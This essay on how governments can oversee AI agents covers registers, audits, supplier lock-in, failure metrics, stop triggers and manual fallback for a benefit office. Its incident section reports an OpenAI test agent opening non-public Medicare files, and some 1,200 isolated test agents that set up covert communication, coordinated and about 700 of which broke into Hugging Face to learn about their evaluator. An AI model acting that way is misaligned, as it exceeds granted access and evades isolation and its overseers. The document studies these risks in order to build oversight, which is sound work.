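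These documents show that people outside the government could find out that it had neglected its own register, and could question officials about it in public. They mostly concern older tools, and they don't show that British agents would make fewer mistakes than Emirati ones. Parliament also voted on the rules in 2025, when it relaxed the restrictions on fully automated decisions but kept a person's right to contest such a decision and have a human intervene.

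Other democracies have little to copy so far. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of 36 member countries use AI in at least one area of government. It also finds that many pilots have little potential to grow, and that governments' internal lists of their AI uses are limited. It is hard for a parliament to supervise agents that are missing from those lists.

The OECD's working group on agentic AI in government, part of its network of senior digital government officials, introduced itself in September 2026. It wants to find out what governing with agents should look like in practice. The members do not expect agents to develop in the same way in every country, because legal systems and technical capacities differ. Their post *Governing with agentic AI* expresses their own views, not official OECD policy. The group could help most by agreeing on a definition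 of a service that an agent runs. If governments all used it, parliaments could compare the UAE's 50% with their own figures.

Advocates of government agents work with both democracies and monarchies. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, spoke at the UAE's retreat in May. In *The Agentic State*, a ChinaTalk interview, he argues that much government work consists of reasoning and routine procedure of the kind agents do well, and that citizens with their own agents may soon have better technology than the officials they deal with. He praises Estonia's AI procurement tools and Ukraine's government chatbot.

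A white paper from his initiative, *The Agentic State* (2025), goes further and describes "living laws" that agents would adjust continuously to meet policy targets. Democracies already let some figures change automatically, such as pensions that rise with prices, because parliament has approved the formula. An agent that changed who qualifies for a benefit to meet a spending target would be making law, and parliament would learn of the change only afterwards.

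### Whether AI makes bureaucracy easier to scrutinise

Nick Caputo, who studies AI and law at Johns Hopkins University, defines bureaucracy as society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding and remembering at scale. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to improve all four functions. AGI could also make bureaucracy "scrutable" by letting outsiders examine how an agency reached its decisions.

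In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) replies that Caputo describes what an agency can produce but leaves out what its officials want. If their incentives stay the same, he argues, officials will use better tools to write better justifications for what they already meant to do, which he calls "scrutability theater". Reading an agency's reasoning helps outsiders only if the agency decided on those grounds.

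Broughel's main example is how US agencies make regulations. An agency must publish a draft rule, invite comments and consider them, and a court may strike down the rule if the agency ignored an important comment. In a government survey of 52 offices, nearly all reported that comments had led to some substantive change. A detailed comment used to take expertise and often a lawyer, so it suggested the sender had something at stake and something worth saying. Anyone can now produce one with AI. If officials can no longer tell which comments come from people who know the subject, they may discount them all, and those people will stop writing.

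Broughel compares this to the economist George Akerlof's account of used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one offer a low price for both, so owners of good cars don't sell. Fake comments were a problem before generative AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet regulation were fabricated.

In a note on Broughel's essay, Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks AGI might create those incentives, because Congress, the courts and the public could use it to check agencies' decisions directly.

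Robodebt gives each of them some support. Better information would probably have changed little inside the Australian department, which was already ignoring its lawyers and the tribunal. But if outsiders could have searched the unpublished rulings with AI, they might have seen within months that the department kept losing on the same point.

The dispute therefore depends largely on whether outsiders get the original records or only the agency's account of them. An auditor could repeat the benefit office's test of a disputed fact on 500 refusals, each time removing the fact that the letter gives as the reason. If the agent still refuses most of them, the letters do not give the real reasons. Caputo's hope is justified if the agency then changes its practice, but Broughel is right if it only improves the letters.

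A government can also become more transparent to its own leader without becoming more transparent to anyone else. *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* criticises accounts of AGI that treat bureaucracy as a matter of central coordination. It argues that one version of this thinking encouraged DOGE, the US initiative that cut federal staff and sought access to agencies' data in 2025. A president who can search every file gains a great deal of control over officials, but this does not help Congress unless it can search the files too.

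### Why a state might stop needing its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that could arise even if every agent did its job well. For a state, the argument runs as follows:

1. States have served people's interests partly because they could not function without people. A government needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its policies, and a population that broadly cooperates.
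2. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at more and more of this work. Companies and governments that keep people fall behind competitors that don't, so few can hold out alone.
3. The state draws more of its revenue from AI profits and less from wages, and it relies on agents where it used to rely on staff. Strikes, resignations and emigration then cost it less.
4. People can still vote, but a government that ignored them would have less to fear, because it needs less from them.
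5. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which speeds up the earlier steps.
6. In the end, people have too little influence left to reverse the change. No AI system has to plan this or seek power.

Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to a permanent loss of human control over society. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, compares states in such a future to those that get most of their money from oil. Oil-funded governments need their citizens' work less, and the paper argues that this gives them less reason to look after their citizens. It recommends that governments pass the tax while they still have a reason to do so.

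The comparison is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper claims that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong. Several Gulf states, including the UAE, provide generous services to citizens who have little power to change the government. Norway has a great deal of oil and remains democratic, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found oil. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil tends to hinder democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found in 2011 that it does not generally do so.

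Pensioners are a good counterexample to the claim that governments respond only to people they need. Most do no paid work and few could organise a strike, yet governments hesitate to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the state still needs the pensioners' children, as well as officials and soldiers who would refuse to serve a government that cancelled an election. This is plausible, but it means the danger would come later, when agents have replaced most of those officials and soldiers too.

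Rulers may also find it harder to do without people than the argument implies. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* points out that AI systems need engineers and data scientists to build and run them, so a ruler who replaces officials with AI comes to depend on these specialists. Officials can also resist. A Chinese system that searched more than 150 government databases flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, but local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it was used to monitor. Still, a ruler can reward or threaten a few hundred engineers more easily than a million officials, and agents may eventually do much of the engineering.

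Others doubt the second step. In *AI as Social Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi object that debates about AI still rest on a science-fiction idea from the 1990s that machines will suddenly surpass people and transform everything. This objection is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, because their argument requires only gradual improvement, although that improvement must lead to AI outcompeting people in nearly every role. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) argues that AI strengthens whoever uses it, so it can help people who want to spread power as well as those who want to concentrate it.

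Researchers can check some of these claims over time. Personal income taxes and social security contributions provide about half of tax revenue in OECD countries, so the third step has not gone far. If that share fell sharply while governments kept or raised support for people without jobs, the argument would look weaker. It would look stronger if governments that relied less on taxing wages also became less likely to follow public opinion, obey court rulings or give way to strikes. Researchers would have to compare countries that adopted AI at different speeds, because public influence can decline for many other reasons.

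Refusing to use agents would also be dangerous. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) build on the idea that freedom survives in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong enough to restrain each other. They argue that AGI could push a country out of this corridor, towards either a state that controls everyone or one too weak to govern companies and groups with better AI. A tax authority without agents, for example, may be unable to audit a company that uses thousands of them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore a better reason for strengthening legal controls early, while governments still need their citizens' cooperation, than for keeping agents out of government.

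### Laws, audits and contracts

Parliament's first control is the statute that authorises agents to make decisions. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act lets the minister choose which decisions under the main migration laws computer programs may make, so parliament never has to vote on which kinds of visa a program may refuse. Germany's general rule is stricter because it excludes decisions that involve discretion. A government with hundreds of agents could attach a list of permitted decisions to the statute and require a parliamentary vote to add to it.

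A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. For the 2024 Olympics, France allowed AI to detect events such as sudden crowd movements in live camera footage, but only until 31 March 2025. It banned facial recognition in the trial. The law also required an evaluation, which found that the software worked well for some tasks and poorly for others. When parliament tried to extend the trial through a bill on transport security, the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the bill, so supporters had to make their case again.

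If the authority of 200 agents lapsed on the same day, parliament would probably renew it for all of them without reviewing each one. With evenly staggered four-year terms, it would have 50 to consider each year. The clause also works only if the offices have kept enough staff to do the work, since parliament can't let an agent's authority lapse when nobody else can pay the benefits.

Public registers show supervisors which AI systems the government uses. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires US federal agencies to keep inventories of their uses of AI, and the lists they published in December 2024 contained more than 1,700 uses. Britain's register, which was nearly empty, was based on government policy rather than a statute, though a statute would not have been enough without someone to check for missing entries. For each agent, a register should give the legal basis, the responsible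 official, the supplier, the error rate and the date its instructions were last changed. Security agencies will want exemptions, but a parliamentary committee could inspect their entries in private.

Auditors in many countries already have broad legal rights to government records. The Netherlands Court of Audit used its powers to examine nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that six failed basic requirements, such as protection against bias or unauthorised access. But these rights are of little use if the records no longer exist. The EU AI Act will require organisations that deploy high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If an organisation keeps them only that long, an auditor who starts her annual review in March could find that the previous summer's logs are gone. A government should keep logs at least until the audit and any appeals are finished,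 and its contracts should give auditors the same access to suppliers' logs as to its own.

Procurement should count as a way to control AI as well as to adopt it, because a government that can't leave its supplier can't enforce much against it. OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI* lists procurement among the "enablers" of adoption, separately from the "guardrails". The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to switch provider and take their data with them, and it bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. This makes it easier to replace an agent that runs as a cloud service, but another supplier's model may still behave differently with the same data and instructions.

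The UAE has reduced this risk by building a gateway through which departments can use several commercial and open-source models. WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026) reports that nine technology companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, will help train federal staff, so the government also relies on outside companies for skills. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) describes the programme's wider group of partners. A department whose only working agent runs on one company's model still depends on that company, however many partners the programme has.

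The contract should give the government ownership of the agent's instructions, logs and test cases, and require the supplier to help with a handover at a price fixed in advance. Once a year, the office should run a few hundred past files through a rival supplier's model and compare the decisions. If the rival model does nearly as well, the office can negotiate the next contract knowing it could switch suppliers. If it does badly, the office has at least a year to find out why before it needs a replacement.

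## Detecting failures, reporting them and withdrawing the agent

A second supplier helps the benefit office only if someone notices that its present agent is failing. To detect failures, the office can collect figures on errors in each group of applicants, successful appeals, actions outside the agent's remit, drafts that caseworkers change, and complaints. Any one of these figures can look good while the agent is doing badly.

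### What to measure after launch

Reviewers estimate error rates by group from the samples they check, and only for groups the office records. An office that doesn't record who used an interpreter can't see that the agent misreads translated tenancy agreements. The rates also depend on which files the agent keeps. Suppose it gets 100 of 1,000 files from self-employed applicants wrong. If it instead passes the 500 hardest files, which contain 90 of the errors, to caseworkers, its error rate falls from 10% to 2%, although it reads accounts no better than before. The office also has to check those 500 files, since the caseworkers may make the same mistakes.

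Successful appeals are even easier to misread. In the earlier appeal-fee example, the office wrongly refused 300 of 3,000 applications a month. Before tenants had agents, 150 of 300 appeals came from wrongly refused households; afterwards, with no fee, 270 of 900 did. If only the justified appeals succeed, the success rate falls from 50% to 30%, so the office seems to be improving, but successful appeals rise from 5% to 9% of all refusals, so it also seems to be getting worse. The office made the same number of mistakes throughout, and only a random sample of refusals would show that.

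The office can count the orders that the payment system rejects for exceeding the agent's limits. A rise may mean that the agent has changed, or only that engineers tightened a limit. The count also leaves out anything the agent did in systems that the office doesn't log, so incidents may have occurred even in a month with none recorded.

If caseworkers change 2% of the agent's drafts, either the drafts are good or the caseworkers have stopped reading them. The office can plant errors in some drafts to help find out which. It can also assign files to caseworkers at random. If one caseworker then changes 8% of several hundred drafts and another changes 0.5%, the difference probably comes from the caseworkers rather than the agent.

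Complaints fall when a service improves, but also when people give up. A tenant who has phoned three times without an answer may borrow the rent from her sister and never call again. The office should count unfinished applications and check the files of people who never complained. Before tenants had agents, 2,700 refused households a month did not appeal, and 150 of those refusals were wrong. A caseworker who rechecked a random 200 of these files would find about 11 wrong refusals.

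Managers shouldn't set targets for any of these figures. A caseworker under pressure to change fewer drafts can simply approve more of them.

### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally opened non-public files in a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was looking for figures on public medical spending. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had given the agent no role and did not know it existed. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and the government called the impact minor.

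The table uses Australian dates. Most come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent opens the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past tests |
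| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and other ministers hear of it, as does Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
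| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a rapid review |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the incident and about 29 more to tell the agency, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At the hearing, Kwon accepted that the company should have given notice sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

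**Who had to notify whom.** OpenAI apparently had no specific legal duty to tell the government. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that such reporting was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australia's existing data breach rules protect people whose personal information leaks, so they probably didn't apply to health statistics and file names. Inside the government, Services Australia had to inform its minister, whose office told the prime minister's office. Nobody seems to have settled in advance who would tell the AI Safety Institute. On 19 September, one of the minister's staff asked whether Services Australia had told the institute, and it had not.

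A legal duty would not guarantee prompt notice either. Services Australia has such a duty for its own breaches of personal data. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that auditors found the agency processed only 27% of confirmed cases on time between July 2019 and June 2025. Both sides may also prefer silence. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing unless both agreed. Silence can be justified while a weakness has not been fixed, but an outside body should decide how long it lasts.

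Albanese said that the recommendations included mandatory reporting, but the text only asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government has not published the full review. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a regulator that could impose significant penalties. The police opened no criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

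A 72-hour reporting deadline that runs from discovery would have made OpenAI give notice in mid-August, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before the company noticed. A company that faces penalties for late reports might also search its records less eagerly. The ministers' plan partly addresses this, because developers would also have to maintain security controls and allow independent evaluation of their models, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he credits this monitoring for a warning that reached the New South Wales government within 48 hours of a later incident. This is the company's own account of one case, but it suggests that faster detection can save more time than a stricter deadline.

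The review also recommends exploring protection for companies that report incidents and near misses. Without it, the company that looks hardest for its own failures has the most to lose. But if the protection is too broad, a company could escape punishment for negligence by reporting it first. Parliament could bar regulators from using the report itself as evidence while still letting them investigate the conduct by other means.

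The benefit office can write its own reporting rules into the agent's appointment and the supplier's contract. If the office suspects that the agent has entered another organisation's system, it should phone a named person there within a day and send a fuller report within a week. It should give the auditor the same notice. The office should tell tenants as soon as it knows that a fault may have affected their money or data. The supplier must warn the office about faults that other customers have found in the same model.

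### Why groups of agents need rules of their own

OpenAI found the Medicare incident because it was searching through past tests after a much larger incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that this search goes back to November 2025.

The larger incident was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents were taking part in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, and each was supposed to work in isolation. As Törnberg recounts, they found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries, divided up tasks and developed common conventions. About 700 of them joined the break-in, which was meant to obtain information about the system that evaluated them.

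DeBardeleben emphasises that the agents kept pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, while Törnberg thinks their coordination produced shared objectives beyond that goal. On either view, testing a single agent would not have revealed what hundreds could do together.

Groups of agents can also fail without any misconduct. Suppose three agents check each of the benefit office's files, and each misses 10% of the errors. If they miss errors independently, about one error in 1,000 gets past all three. If they run on the same model, they may all miss the same 10%. With 400 errors a month, up to 40 would get through instead of probably none, and the office would see all three agents agree each time.

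Törnberg proposes seven principles for the rules that govern such groups. He draws them from research on how people cooperate, organise work and establish facts, and applies them to scientific publishing. The third column below shows how they apply to government agents.

| Principle | What it requires | Possible use in government | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal provision of collective goods | Those who use a shared resource contribute to it | An office that uses the tax authority's data reports the errors its agent finds | Operators send worthless reports to keep their access |
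| Accountable and contestable authority | Decisions have recorded reasons and an independent appeal | Any office can challenge the agent that reconciles conflicting records | A few evaluators gain power and reward conformity |
| Functional differentiation | Tasks with conflicting standards stay separate | The agent that drafts a decision never checks it | The separate parts coordinate badly |
| Epistemic pluralism and independence | Judgements come from different sources, made separately | Checking agents use different models and can't see one another's results | Different models still share some errors |
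| Institutionalised criticism and correction | Results stay open to challenge, and corrections reach whatever relied on them | A corrected income also reaches the childcare office | Pointless challenges take up time |
| Human direction and delegated autonomy | People set the aims and acceptable risks; agents choose the methods | The council sets the purpose of the benefit agents | Agents pursue whatever the office measures |
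| Institutional learning and adaptation | People watch how agents respond to the rules and revise them | The auditor regularly reads messages between agents | Agents develop habits that get round the rules |

None of this is proven. Rules that work among people often rely on reputation, which does little to constrain an agent that its operator can copy or replace, so Törnberg makes the operator accountable. He expects the principles to conflict at times, because sharing more information helps agents cooperate but makes their judgments less independent. His proposed experiments could test whether a group of agents keeps to its assigned aims, but not whether those aims are legitimate. Törnberg has a stake in the idea because he designed and runs MoltJournal, a not-for-profit journal for research agents that puts five of the principles into practice.

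A government can use some of the principles before the results arrive. Checking with a second model costs little, and keeping separate records costs almost nothing. A credit system that makes agents earn their access is riskier and should start as a small trial.

### When to stop the agent, and who may do it

Officials who launched an agent have reasons to explain away bad figures. If the council sets the triggers for withdrawal in advance, nobody has to argue during a crisis about whether the figures justify it. The thresholds in this table are invented. Each threshold needs a sample large enough that chance alone will rarely trigger it.

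| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent does something its appointment forbids | Suspend all its authority at once |
| The log has gaps, or someone changed the instructions without approval | Suspend payments until the auditor has a complete record |
| More than 2% of the sampled grants are wrong | A caseworker signs every grant |
| More than 5% of the decisions for one group are wrong | Caseworkers take over that group's files |
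| The supplier changes the model without notice | Suspend the agent until it passes the launch tests again |

Some of these responses are partial because stopping the agent completely can do more harm than the fault. With an error rate of 2%, the agent mishandles 400 files a month, but switching it off could leave 15,000 households waiting. If the fault affects only self-employed applicants, the office can take back their 1,000 files and leave the rest with the agent.

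Fixed triggers will miss some faults, so the head of the office, her deputy and the city's auditor should each be able to stop the agent on suspicion, without anyone else's approval. Any caseworker should be able to halt the agent's work on a single file. Restarting the agent should be harder than stopping it. The agent should first have to pass a test on the files that revealed the fault, and then the head of the office and someone outside it should both have to agree. A mayor could also abuse the power to stop the agent, for example by using a long "safety pause" to save money before the end of the year, so the office should report every stop to the council the same day, with the reason and a date for review.

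### Pending cases and past decisions

Once the office revokes the agent's credential, the city must have another way to send the payments it already owes. An ordinary program can repeat last month's amounts, so households that already receive the benefit should notice no change.

The city should sort new applications by how far the agent had got. If the award letter has gone out, the grant is the city's decision, and the city should pay it while a caseworker checks it. If the agent had recorded a result but sent no letter, a caseworker should decide the case from the evidence without relying on that result. Applications the agent had not started should go into a queue, with households at risk of eviction first. Applicants should keep their original application date so that the delay does not reduce their benefit.

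The office then has to find past decisions with the same fault. If the agent prepared 60,000 files in the three months before anyone noticed, and 2% of them involved redundancy pay, a search of the log should find about 1,200 files. Reviewing these at thirty minutes each would take 600 hours. If the log can't identify them, staff have to reread all 60,000, which would occupy about 21 reviewers for a year. In FedScoop's *Agentic AI is coming to government faster than its guardrails*, the former FBI agent Jason Truppi claims that most agencies can't consistently reconstruct which data and permissions an AI system used for an action. He founded a technology company and offers no measurements, but an office can easily test itself by picking ten old decisions and trying to reconstruct the data and permissions used for each.

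Refusals and reductions come first, even if the time limit for an appeal has passed and the tenant never complained. Overpayments are more contentious, because the money belongs to the public. Britain's housing benefit rules offer a reasonable compromise. A council generally can't reclaim an overpayment caused by an official error if the tenant did not contribute to it and could not reasonably have known about it.

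### Keeping the capacity to work without the agent

The figures in this example are invented. The office receives 20,000 applications a month and has 50 caseworkers. A caseworker who is in practice can decide 100 applications a month without the agent, so all 50 together can decide 5,000. If the agent stops for one month, 15,000 applications are left undecided.

The safest option would be to keep enough trained people to handle all 20,000 without the agent. That would take 200 caseworkers, 150 of whom would have little to do while the agent worked. Few councils would pay for this, so most will have to combine cheaper arrangements.

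| Arrangement | Files decided in the month | Files left waiting | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 caseworkers who are out of practice | 3,000 | 17,000 | The office discovers the problem during the crisis |
| Regular manual work | 5,000 | 15,000 | Takes staff time every month |
| Regular manual work and a reserve of 50 people | 8,000 | 12,000 | The reserve needs training and may be busy elsewhere |
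| Regular manual work and a slower service with provisional payments | 5,000 | 15,000, with help towards the rent | Some money goes to households that don't qualify |

Each caseworker might decide ten files a month from start to finish without the agent, which takes the team about 600 hours. This adds no capacity beyond the 5,000, but it keeps that number realistic and lets the office compare the results with the agent's. It also reveals practical problems, such as a registry that only the agent can now search.

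The reserve could consist of former caseworkers who have moved to other city jobs. The table assumes they start after a week and work at four-fifths of normal speed. They are more useful in a long stop, when the backlog would otherwise grow by 15,000 a month. However, if many cities use the same model, they may all have to stop using it on the same day, and a city that planned to borrow staff from a neighbour would get none.

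A slower service costs the city little because the burden falls on the tenants. Provisional payments shift some of that burden back to the city. If the office pays €300 to each of the 15,000 waiting households and would eventually refuse 15% of them, about €675,000 goes to households that don't qualify. Limiting the payments to households that could lose their homes would cost much less, but caseworkers would have to spend time identifying them.

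Regular manual work should come first because the other arrangements depend on people who still know how to do the job. Provisional payments are suitable for a stoppage of a few weeks, but the office needs the reserve for a longer one.

Clearing the backlog also takes time once the agent is back. If 70% of the 15,000 waiting applications are clear claims, the agent has 10,500 extra grants to make. Its daily cap of €250,000 allows about 833 grants of average size, and new applications use 667 of them. At 166 extra grants a day, the agent needs about three months. The council could raise the cap, but that would give more freedom to an agent that had just failed. It would be safer to raise it in small steps, each after a clean sample.

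The office should rehearse all this by switching the agent off for one ordinary working day every few months. About 950 applications arrive that day, and the caseworkers decide roughly 240. They and the agent can clear most of the rest over the following week. If the deputy can't find the form that revokes the credential, or the bank's register takes six hours to update, the harm is a short delay for about 700 households.
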